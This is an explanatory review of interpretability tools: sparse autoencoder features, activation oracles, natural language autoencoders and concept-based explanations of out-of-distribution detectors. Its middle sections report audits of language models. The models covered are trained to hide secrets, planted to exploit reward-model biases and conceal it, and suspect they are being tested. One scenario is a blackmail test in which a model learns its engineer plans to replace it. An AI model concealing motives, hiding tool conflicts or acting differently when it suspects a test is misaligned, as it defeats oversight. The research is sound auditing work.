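| Method | 40 categories | RobustAD, original conditions | RobustAD, changed conditions |
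|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.8724 | 0.8745 | 0.6069 |
| Distractors removed | 0.8808 | 0.8842 | 0.6496 |
| Anomaly features amplified | 0.8819 | 0.8917 | 0.6723 |
| Both edits | 0.8857 | 0.9056 | 0.6599 |
| Both edits, labels from calibration AUROC | 0.8811 | 0.8910 | 0.5638 |
| Both edits, random features | 0.8545 | 0.8906 | 0.6062 |
| Linear probe on the whole picture | 0.7872 | 0.8517 | 0.6482 |

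On the 40 categories, editing the same number of randomly chosen features made the detector worse, so the choice of features matters. But choosing them well doesn't necessarily require a language model. In one control, De Santis and colleagues labelled a feature as an anomaly if its AUROC on the calibration pictures was above 0.5 and as a distractor if it was below. Editing with these labels achieved about two-thirds of the improvement that the language model's labels gave. When the researchers blurred the pictures or changed their brightness, contrast or noise, the language model's labels raised the average from 0.8066 to 0.8210, and the control raised it to 0.8190.

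The language model's labels had a much larger advantage under RobustAD's real changes, where the control fell to 0.5638, below the unedited detector. This may be because a feature for a background detail is sometimes, by chance, stronger in the defective calibration pictures. The control would then amplify that feature, whereas a language model that recognises the background can label it a distractor.

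However, this result depends largely on one product, circuit boards. Under changed conditions, unedited PatchCore had an AUROC of 0.394 on them, which is worse than guessing. The language model's labels raised it to 0.521, while the control lowered it to 0.289. For metal parts and piled bags, both changed the AUROC by less than 0.02. Circuit boards therefore account for about 80% of the average improvement from 0.6069 to 0.6599, and their detector only became roughly as good as guessing.

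The results for circuit boards also explain why random edits helped under RobustAD's original conditions, where they produced about half of the improvement. For circuit boards, the part of the signal that the SAE captured ranked the pictures better by itself than the full signal did. Amplifying almost any features probably helped by giving that part more weight.

### Testing the features one at a time

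To test the individual labels, which an improved average can't validate, De Santis and colleagues removed or doubled each feature separately in all 43 categories and measured how the scores of normal and defective pictures changed. Changing an anomaly feature should affect defective pictures more than normal ones. On average it did, both for removal and for doubling, and chance would very rarely produce differences as large (*p* was about 0.000002 in both tests).

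Distractors did not differ significantly between normal and defective pictures. A distractor that affects both groups equally can still do harm. Glare that adds 4 to the scores of an equal share of good and scratched cans leaves the average gap between the groups unchanged, but it can put individual cans in the wrong order.

The difference between the two kinds of feature came mostly from the minority with the strongest effects, so these tests provide little evidence about a typical feature. They also check each feature's label rather than its name. If GPT-5.6 Sol called a dent a scratch but correctly labelled it an anomaly, the detector would improve just as much, but the inspector would read the wrong word. The researchers did not test whether the names predict when the features are active, as Paulo and colleagues did for text.

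The labels vary with the model that assigns them. On ten categories, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the open model Gemma 4 on 81% of the features and with Qwen3.5, another open model, on 70%. Labels from all three models still improved the detector, Gemma's slightly more than GPT's. AUROC can therefore improve even when many of the labels are questionable.

The benefit also depends on the image network. On five categories, both edits together raised the AUROC by 0.029 with DINOv3, the network used in the main experiments, but lowered it by 0.002 with WideResNet-50, an older network often used with PatchCore. WideResNet-50 started higher, at 0.921 compared with 0.897, so the edited DINOv3 detector was only slightly better than the unedited WideResNet-50 detector. On artificially degraded pictures, the edited DINOv3 detector was clearly better, at 0.872 compared with 0.830.

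De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that their method, unlike PatchCore alone, needs some defective examples, and that it makes the detector worse in some categories. They also warn that a single feature may still respond to several unrelated things, and there are no correct names to check the generated ones against. An inspector can use a name to decide what to check first, but should look at the product before dismissing an alarm.

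### Features in robots

A label can also describe when a feature is active rather than what it depicts. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) used such labels to compare seven robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Three predict actions directly, while the other four also learn to predict how the scene will change. Six of the seven completed between 95% and 98% of their tasks in the simulated LIBERO collection, so comparing success rates revealed little about how they differed.

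Mai and colleagues trained SAEs on the policies' activations and sorted the features into three groups. Memorized features are active only in a few specific episodes or arrangements of objects. Reactive features follow what is happening now, such as the gripper closing on an object. Predictive features carry information about a later state or action.

The researchers labelled the features without a language model. They inspected about 45 features per policy by hand, then trained a logistic regression to label the rest from seven statistics. These included the share of episodes in which a feature was active, how long it stayed active and how closely its direction matched later activations. In cross-validation on LIBERO, the classifier agreed with the hand labels 90.5% of the time.

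LingBot-VA, a policy that generates the next images before choosing an action, had the highest share of predictive features. They made up 53% of the live features in the part of the network that represents those future images, and 17% in the part that represents the current scene. In the three direct policies, the share never exceeded 1.2%.

It is less certain that these features anticipate anything. In one of the policies, Mai and colleagues found that the statistic for matching later activations stayed about as high when they reversed the time order. It may therefore partly measure things that stay the same throughout an episode, such as the objects on the table. The hand-labelled examples from the direct policies also included no predictive features, so the classifier had little opportunity to learn what one would look like in those policies.

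The researchers also tested whether the features helped predict a robot's success. Leaving out the statistics on predictive features lowered the AUROC by 0.060 for activations about the future and by 0.112 for those about actions, but raised it by 0.028 for those about the current scene. The researchers did not change any features while a robot was working, and they describe their evidence as associative. After a failure, an engineer could use the labels to choose which features to investigate, but not to identify the cause.

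### Finding a concept and detecting one

If an inspector already knows which defect to look for, a probe trained directly on the activations is usually the better choice. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary probes with probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features across 113 text classification tasks. For each task, the researchers selected the method that did best on validation data, once from ordinary probes alone and once with SAE probes included. Including SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement, even with few examples or unbalanced classes. In a separate comparison where some labels were wrong, an SAE probe did no better than an ordinary one.

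A weak baseline can make SAEs look better than they are. When Kantamneni and colleagues took each feature's highest value over the whole text, SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes on about 20% of the tasks they tried. After they let the ordinary probes use the whole text too, that share fell to 9%.

One feature shows why SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones when the type of text changed. It detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in French translations. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that it was inactive on the French phrase. Another feature detected Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

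Peng and colleagues argue that such results don't count against using SAEs to find concepts that nobody has specified. An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the activations it came from, so a probe on the original activations has an advantage when the concept is known. But training a probe requires labels for the concept, and an SAE can supply a list of candidate concepts without them. They cite Movva and colleagues, who used SAE features to generate hypotheses about what makes people click on news headlines. These hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from other methods, and people rated them as more helpful.

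Unreliable features also do less harm in discovery than in detection. If a feature leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about surprise attract readers, the researcher can label headlines for surprise directly and test the idea without the feature. In detection, every time the feature fails to activate when it should, the result is an error.

In Kantamneni and colleagues' own study, an SAE feature led the researchers to a flaw in a dataset. The feature separated human writing from ChatGPT text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. When the researchers looked at the data, they found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space. They later found the same flaw with an ordinary probe by examining which words it responded to most, so the SAE wasn't strictly necessary.

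There is also some doubt about how much the learned directions contribute. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs with versions in which some parts kept their random starting values. When probes could use five features at a time, the partly random versions scored only 3% to 8% lower. An SAE can therefore do well on such a test without having learned the network's own concepts, so it is more important to check each discovered concept on new data.

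The inspection study is a partial exception to the advantage of probes. The edited detector scored 0.8857 on the 40 categories, while the linear probe scored 0.7872. But that probe had few defective examples and used activations averaged over the whole picture, which can hide a small scratch. A probe on individual patches would be a fairer comparison. If an SAE reveals a defect that nobody had listed, an inspector can collect examples of it and train such a probe to detect it.

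## Descriptions of activations in sentences

A sparse autoencoder can describe activations only in terms of the fixed set of directions it learned in training. Two newer methods use a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. An activation oracle answers a question about the activations, while a natural language autoencoder describes them without being given a question. Researchers developed both methods to interpret language models, so they help locate faults in a network rather than in a physical machine.

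### Questions for an activation oracle

In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained a language model to answer questions about activations, a task they called LatentQA. The questions were about instructions that the model under study had received, such as to act like a pirate. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a model more broadly and tested it on problems very unlike those in its training.

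The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study, the target. Its prompt contains a layer number, a placeholder for each activation vector and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the method adds each target vector *v* to the oracle's own vector *h* at the matching placeholder:

new *h* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖.

If *h* has length 10 and *v* has length 200, *v* is scaled down to length 10 before the two are added. This scaling lets one oracle read vectors from different layers, but it discards their original lengths.

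The training set had about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle predicted the text just before or after the tokens that the activations came from, a task that requires no labels. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions from seven labelled datasets, such as whether a statement was true. The remaining 64,000 were LatentQA questions about instructions. All the activations came from the original models, but Karvonen and colleagues then used the oracles on versions that had been trained further.

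### Four auditing tests

Three of the tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. In one, based on the game Taboo, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. In another, the models behaved as if they knew the user's gender but said they did not, and the oracle again beat the earlier activation methods. In the third, the models followed an encoded instruction that they would not reveal. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier activation method, but prompts designed to make the models reveal it worked better.

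The fourth test used six models trained to give bad advice on money, medicine or extreme sports. The oracle was given the difference between each model's activations and those of the model it was trained from, on the same harmless prompt. An auditing agent used the oracle's answers to work out what the extra training had been about. The agent averaged 2 out of 5, the same as with an earlier method that needs tuning for each task. A score of 2 means the agent identified the subject of the advice but didn't recognize that anything was wrong with it. Only one of the six models behaved badly outside the subject it was trained on, so a higher score may not have been possible.

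### Answers that don't come from the activations

The prompts in these tests did not state the secrets openly. In ordinary use, an oracle can often answer correctly by reconstructing the nearby text and reasoning from it, a shortcut called text inversion. It may also draw a conclusion that the target never drew. In Anthropic's example, the target has picked up several facts about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle might combine the facts itself and report that conclusion as the target's belief.

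The experiments in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* were designed to rule out text inversion, using a released oracle for the open model Qwen3-32B. In one experiment, the target worked on problems that were either complete or lacked necessary information, such as the length and width of a pool. The oracle received only the activations for 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", whose words did not reveal which version the target had been given. It gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It never correctly identified what was missing, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing. The activations for so few words may not have contained the answer, but the false reports would still be errors.

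Another experiment used 20 prompts to test whether the oracle could detect when a user's stated preference had changed the target's answer. The oracle's AUROC was 0.60. An ordinary probe scored 0.77, but on its own training data. On reasoning problems, about half of the oracle's answers were vague or generic. On censored subjects such as the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989, it sometimes gave more information without any activations than with them. The oracle was a copy of a Qwen model, so those facts could already have been in its weights. It did better when the researchers added a weak "pirate" direction to the activations, which it detected while the target's text still looked almost normal.

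*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) traces part of the problem to the training questions. Activations often don't contain the answers to LatentQA questions, so training on those questions can reward guessing. The paper's replacement questions are about the next part of the target model's written reasoning, and a language model words them so that the preceding text reveals little about the answers. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that developed blind spots for particular concepts after further training on activations from models with secret words.

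### A description that has to rebuild the activation

An oracle can answer only the questions that somebody thinks to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed the need for a question in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA), developed at Anthropic, has two parts that both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer turns one activation vector into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor turns the paragraphs back into a vector. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes this as replacing the code that a sparse autoencoder learns with an English description. With an NLA, nobody has to name the parts of a learned code afterwards.

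Training minimises

loss = average of ‖*a* − *R*(*V*(*a*))‖²,

where *a* is the activation vector, *V* the verbalizer and *R* the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it writes descriptions, and those that lead to closer reconstructions become more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the NLA's loss to the loss from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives a loss of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so they lost between a fifth and two-fifths of the variance.

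### Keeping the text readable

The loss doesn't require the text to make sense to a person, and in some early runs the text turned into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both parts on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 described what a language model would need to notice in a passage to predict the next words. After this initial training alone, the reconstructions explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. During the main training, a penalty discouraged the verbalizer from drifting far from the style of the summaries.

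The two parts could still have developed a private code within normal-looking sentences, but rewording the sentences would destroy such a code. When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the reconstructions got only slightly worse. Denamganaï (2026) found much the same for a released NLA for an open model in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, where paraphrasing a description did only 2.1% as much damage as replacing it with the description of a different conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still expect that enough further training would produce a private code.

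### Invented details

Readable descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Such errors are usually related to the text's actual subject. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) identifies a gap in the training objective that helps to explain this. A text can yield a good reconstruction of the activation even if some of its statements are false. Denamganaï measured the gap by using the reconstructor to judge between pairs of descriptions, on the grounds that no reader could be more sympathetic to the verbalizer. The description whose reconstruction lay closer to the real activation won. The verbalizer's own description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations.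 Against versions of itself with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it won only 60.2% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing (35 cases, standard error 6.7 points).

However, the test treats the verbalizer's original text as true. If some of the claims were already fabricated before they were changed, the judge had no basis for preferring the originals, and the 60.2% understates how well it detects false claims.

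Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest reading the descriptions for themes rather than details, and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens because these are more often true. Deleting a true claim also tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, addressed the problem during training by using a language model to compare each description with the source text, then rewarding the verbalizer for true claims and penalizing it for false ones. Applying this reward from the start mostly made the verbalizer vague, since "academic event" is harder to get wrong than the name of a university. Applying it only in a short final phase made the checkable claims substantially more accurate with little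 extra vagueness. The reward covers claims that can be checked against the text, but does not directly assess claims about the target's own processing, which are the ones an auditor most wants.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to investigate why an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one transcript, the descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", the first plausible clue in the prompt. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They began to suspect faulty training data, and confirmed it by finding examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

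In a second case, a tool was rigged to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate analysis of sparse autoencoder features supported this.

The audit's most important finding concerned safety tests, because a model that recognises a test may not behave as well in real use. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, so it could blackmail the engineer. Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning did not mention a test, but one of the NLA's descriptions read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

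To measure how often the model was aware of being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript and had a language model grade them. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any description indicated a test. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although the model never mentioned being tested there. It reports awareness in 26% of transcripts from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

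Nobody can directly observe whether the model suspected a test, so the researchers checked whether their measure of suspicion responded to changes that ought to affect it. The measure was generally higher in tests than in real use. It rose when they pushed the activations towards a direction for "being tested" and fell when they pushed them away from it. Rewriting the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged.

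These results support the interpretation, but less firmly than one might expect from how many there are. A verbalizer that recovered the text from the activations and recognised the test by itself would also give higher figures for tests than for realistic prompts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this less likely because the verbalizer sees only one activation at a time. Pushing the activations avoids much of the problem, but mainly shows that the verbalizer can detect a direction the researchers added. The grader also counted descriptions that only identified the format of SWE-bench, and a model can recognise a famous set of problems without suspecting a trap.

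### Turning sentences back into numbers

An alarm needs a numerical threshold, but the figure of 26% depends on the choice of 50 tokens per transcript. If about 0.6% of descriptions indicated a test, independently of one another, 26% of transcripts would contain at least one such description among 50. With ten tokens per transcript, the same rate would give 6%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model suspects a test. In the blackmail scenario, the measure was even lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly mentioned its suspicion, because 50 random tokens often missed the relevant passage.

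An oracle can provide a number more directly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether the target believes it is in evaluation or deployment, then subtracts the oracle's score for one word from its score for the other. It repeats the question with the options reversed to cancel any preference for the last one. The result can serve as an ordinary indicator, but the researcher has to choose the property in advance, as with a probe. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10%.

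### Audits with a known answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs help when the truth is known, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so. An auditing agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting such biases.

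Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. Sparse autoencoder features revealed individual quirks, such as the one about chocolate, but not the motive that connected them. The NLA's advantage depended on the set-up. Descriptions from an NLA for a later layer didn't mention reward models, and agents that could search only the early training data found the invented study so easily that an NLA gave no benefit.

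Results from other planted behaviours are also mixed. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied NLAs to lightly fine-tuned versions of the original target models. The NLAs could recover the aim of the fine-tuning before the model had produced a word. At detecting harmful fine-tuning, they beat a method that only questions the model, but not the best methods for comparing two models' activations.

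Bazzani and Mossing tested for information that a model doesn't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's native language or age group, or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone than Qwen3-8B did. An auditor with a stronger model may therefore learn more by giving that model the transcript.

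Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted in *Would this change your answer?*. The open model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". An agent had to predict whether edits like this would change a behaviour. None of the tools tested (oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoder features) improved on reading the transcript alone. Their outputs usually included both the edited concept and the behaviour, but for edits that made a difference, the NLA descriptions included a causal link between the two in only 0.6% of cases.

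### The cost of reading every token

An NLA generates up to about 500 tokens for each activation, so applying it to every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond roughly ten thousand tokens. Probes and sparse autoencoders take far less compute to run.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation needed by averaging activations over a window before describing them. This raises the same difficulty as pooling a probe's scores. Descriptions of the Taboo models mention the secret word mostly at the start of the reply, so wider windows diluted this signal. In another test, a model with a broken tool invented a result and presented it as real. Signs of invention appeared throughout the invented passage, and they became easier to detect as the window widened, until it was longer than the passage.

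## Explaining why a detector rejected an input as unfamiliar

The methods so far mostly explain what a network represents or predicts. Some systems also have a safety check that can withhold a prediction, and operators need to understand its decisions too. Suppose a network sorts photographs of cans into "good", "dented" and "scratched". If it receives a photograph of a bottle, it will still choose one of the three. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is meant to catch such inputs. It scores how closely each input resembles the training data and rejects any that score below a threshold.

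### Why the score alone is hard to act on

The simplest detector uses the probability that the network gives to its chosen class. Networks are often confident about unfamiliar inputs, so other detectors use different quantities. The Energy detector takes the class scores, before the network turns them into probabilities, and computes the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. Class scores of (10, 6) and (4, 0) both give the first class a probability of 0.98, but the Energy detector gives about 10 for the first pair and 4 for the second. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the activations lie from a class average, dividing the distance in each direction by the usual spread in that direction.

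Engineers often set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most rejections are therefore false alarms, and the operator has to decide which ones deserve attention. The score alone doesn't show whether the camera saw a bottle or an ordinary can under a new lamp. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, note that many accurate detectors give no reason for a rejection, which makes the result harder to act on. An explanation can also show what kind of training data is missing, according to the review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025).

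A detector's score may not measure unfamiliarity. A can with a very shallow dent may leave the network undecided between "good" and "dented", and a detector that relies on uncertainty may then reject it, although the training data contained many like it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that common detectors confuse being out-of-distribution with uncertainty or with distance in activation space, and that larger models and more data don't solve this.

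Detectors can also miss conspicuous changes. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detectors in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, partly on photographs of skin lesions with ink marks. The lesions were reddish, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black, although black looks less like the lesion. They suggest that colour shifts lie along directions in which the training activations already vary widely, so the detector discounts them. It divides each shift by the usual spread in that direction, so a shift of 6 counts as 2 where the spread is 3, while a shift of 3 counts as 3 where the spread is 1. These misses matter because black ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by about nine percentage points.

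### Rebuilding the activations from concepts

Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, presented what they believe was the first method for explaining an OOD detector's decisions in terms people understand. The method looks for a set of concepts with enough information to reproduce those decisions.

Each concept is a direction, like a CAV, but the method learns the directions without concept labels. It starts with 100 directions and removes near-duplicates. At each position in the picture, it calculates a concept score for every direction. A small network then tries to rebuild the original activations from the concept scores alone. The method runs the rest of the classifier and the detector on the rebuilt activations and compares the results with those from the originals. This works for many kinds of detector, because it only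 requires rerunning the detector, without any knowledge of how it works.

Their main measure is detection completeness:

completeness = (rebuilt AUROC − 0.5) / (original AUROC − 0.5).

If a detector has an AUROC of 0.90 on the original activations and 0.82 on the rebuilt ones, the completeness is (0.82 − 0.5)/(0.90 − 0.5) = 0.8. The concepts therefore preserve 80% of the detector's advantage over guessing. Without subtracting 0.5, even useless concepts would have a completeness of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56.

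A set of concepts can be complete but hard to use if accepted and rejected pictures have similar concept scores. Choi and colleagues therefore also measure concept separability, the ratio of the spread between the two groups to the spread within them. For a single concept, this is the squared difference between the group averages, divided by the sum of squared deviations from those averages. Suppose three accepted pictures score 5, 6 and 7 for "fur" and three rejected ones score 1, 2 and 3. The averages differ by 4 and the squared deviations add up to 4, so the separability is 16/4 = 4. If the accepted pictures scored 3, 6 and 9 and the rejected ones 0, 2 and 4, the averages would be the same but the separability would fall to 16/26, or about 0.6. The pictures are grouped by the detector's decision, whether or not it was right, because the aim is to explain its decisions.

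### Concepts for the classifier are not enough

Choi and colleagues used Inception-V3, an image network, to classify photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 92% accuracy, and paired it with five detectors. To learn the concepts, they also used 30,000 everyday photographs containing none of the 50 animals as unfamiliar inputs. They tested the detectors on other collections, including Places365, a set of scene photographs.

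The baseline, an earlier method by Yeh and colleagues, learns concepts that let the classifier identify the animals from the rebuilt activations. Choi and colleagues added penalties for differences between the original and rebuilt activations and for differences between the detector's scores on them. They then added a reward for separability. The table shows detection completeness on Places365.

| Detector | Concepts for the classifier only | With both penalties | With separability as well |
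|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.774 | 0.947 | 0.960 |
| ODIN | 0.742 | 0.951 | 0.973 |
| Generalized ODIN | 0.769 | 0.951 | 0.971 |
| Energy | 0.671 | 0.965 | 0.943 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.715 | 0.950 | 0.961 |

The baseline concepts preserved at least 97% of the classifier's advantage over guessing, but only 67% to 77% of the detectors'. The full method raised the detectors' figure to 94% to 97%. Concepts that explain a network's predictions therefore may not explain why a detector rejects an input.

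One possible reason is that training on the classifier's predictions alone doesn't prevent all the class scores from shifting together. If the rebuilt activations lower every class score by 6, for example, the predicted class and its probability stay the same, but the Energy detector's score falls by 6. The first two columns don't show how much of the improvement comes from matching the detector's scores, because the penalty on the activations was added at the same time. In a separate test with the Energy detector, however, giving more weight to matching its scores raised completeness.

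Separability also improved, though the size of the improvement is hard to interpret. Choi and colleagues report separability as a relative gain over the baseline, so the baseline should score 0, but their table lists 0.44 to 0.69 for the baseline and 1.8 to 2.8 for the full method. Giving separability too much weight lowered completeness and made the concepts less coherent, so fewer image patches clearly illustrated each one.

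Completeness is based on AUROC, and two versions of a detector can have the same AUROC but make mistakes on different pictures. The penalty on score differences addresses this during training, and the researchers' plots show that the overall score distributions match much better than with the baseline. An inspector explaining a particular rejection should still check that the detector also rejects the rebuilt version of that picture.

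The method also needs unfamiliar pictures for training, which can be hard to get. Heavily altered versions of the animal photographs worked almost as well for the Energy detector, with a completeness of 0.940 on Places365 compared with 0.943 using unfamiliar pictures.

### Which concepts matter to the detector

An operator can't examine 100 concepts for every rejection, so Choi and colleagues rank them by Shapley value, a measure from game theory. A concept's Shapley value is how much adding it raises completeness on average, taking into account every possible set of concepts already present.

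Suppose there are two concepts, "fur" and "dog's face". Completeness is 0 with neither, 0.5 with fur alone, 0.3 with the face alone and 0.7 with both. Fur adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.45. The face adds 0.3 or 0.2, so its value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.7. A ranking based on each concept alone would ignore their overlap. With 100 concepts there are about 10³⁰ possible sets, too many for an exact calculation, so the values have to be estimated from a sample of sets.

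Choi and colleagues calculate the ranking separately for each predicted class. For pictures that the network classifies as collies, the Energy detector's top two concepts were "furry dog skin" and "oval dog face". For dolphins, the top concepts included "dolphin-like skin" and "wavy surface of the sea". The second describes the background, so the detector might flag a picture of a dolphin in an indoor pool as unfamiliar.

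The ranking describes a whole class, so to explain a decision about one picture, the researchers compare its concept scores with a normal profile, which is the average scores of pictures in the predicted class that the detector correctly accepted as familiar. In their examples, the scores of accepted pictures are close to this profile, while those of rejected pictures clearly differ from it. The difference is much harder to see with the baseline concepts.

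### A real dog in a collection of scenes

Profiles can also help people judge a detector's mistakes. In one case, the detector accepted a picture from Places365 as a familiar collie, which counted as an error. The picture's score for "furry dog skin" was as high as a normal collie's, and it did show a furry dog. The detector's decision was reasonable, and the fault lay partly in the test, which treated every picture in that collection of scenes as unfamiliar.

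The detector also rejected a picture of a horse. The test counted this as an error because horses were among the 50 animals, but the classifier had labelled the horse a collie. The picture's concept scores differed from both the collie profile and the horse profile, where the main concepts were "round brown body" and "brown oval face of horse". Choi and colleagues suggest adding more varied horses to the training data, such as black and white ones. In practice, rejecting this picture would have been useful because it would have prevented a wrong answer.

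Choi and colleagues found that classifier mistakes were the most common cause of detector errors. They don't report how many errors were as reasonable as the one with the dog, so the example doesn't show that the detector is generally better than its AUROC suggests.

### Several normal profiles for each class

A single average can describe a varied class poorly. If half the flamingo pictures show birds in water and half show close-ups of heads, the average profile has a moderate amount of water, which is typical of neither group. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) therefore allows several typical profiles, or prototypes, per class, in a method called prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX).

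PCX also builds the profile from the neurons' relevances instead of their activations. It treats each neuron as a concept, and the neuron's relevance is how much it contributed to the predicted class. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the usual way to compute this, starts with the class score and divides it among the neurons of the previous layer in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron received a total of 4, with 3 from one neuron and 1 from another, those two get three-quarters and one-quarter of its relevance. The procedure then repeats back through the layers. A neuron that responds strongly to the background but hardly affects the prediction therefore has little relevance.

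PCX calculates these profiles for all the training pictures in a class and fits a Gaussian mixture, which describes them as a few overlapping clusters. The centre of each cluster is a prototype. For a new picture, PCX calculates how likely its profile is under the mixture for the predicted class, and a low likelihood marks the picture as unusual. Subtracting the nearest prototype from the picture's profile then shows what is unusual. If the prototype has relevances of 5 for feathers, 4 for red and 1 for water, and the new picture has 5, 1 and 4, the differences are 0, −3 and +3, so the network used red less than normal and water more, perhaps because the photograph shows a pale flamingo in water.

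Relevance works better than activation for this purpose. Dreyer and colleagues tested whether profiles could separate an animal class from similar ones. The average AUROC was 0.71 to 0.83 with relevance, depending on the network, and 0.54 to 0.61 with activations.

PCX also performed well as an OOD detector for networks trained on 200 bird species, with an average AUROC of 0.980 compared with 0.874 for Energy. Much of the gap came from EfficientNet, one of the three networks. On the other two, PCX averaged about 0.985 and Energy about 0.957. Energy did slightly better overall on two other training datasets, so PCX's explanations are a stronger reason to choose it than its accuracy. Anthony and colleagues tested 17 detectors that use hidden layers, including PCX, and all did worse on average when the colour of an ink mark or colour chart differed from that of the skin lesions.

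Comparing profiles can also reveal a fault in the network. PCX accepted a blurry scene that the network had classified as a Windsor tie, and the most relevant concept was blur. Many training pictures of Windsor ties were low-resolution, so the network had learned to associate blur with ties. Unlike the collie case, this mistake was unreasonable, and the remedy is to improve the training data.

A normal profile can also contain a fault. The most relevant concept in the prototype for "carton" was a Chinese watermark that appeared on many training pictures. A new picture could match this prototype because of the watermark, so the prototypes need inspecting before anyone relies on them. Using single neurons as concepts is another difficulty, since a neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Dreyer and colleagues leave open which set of directions is easiest for people to interpret.

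### A roof window mistaken for a car

*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) extends PCX from models that classify whole pictures to models that outline floods and find cars in drone photographs. Because a photograph may contain many cars, the method calculates a separate profile for each detected object.

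The car detector had four prototypes: white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and a mixed group of blurry cars. The detector used the usual car concepts much less for the last group, which made up 11% of the training examples. Heydari and colleagues suggest warning the user when a new detection falls into this group.

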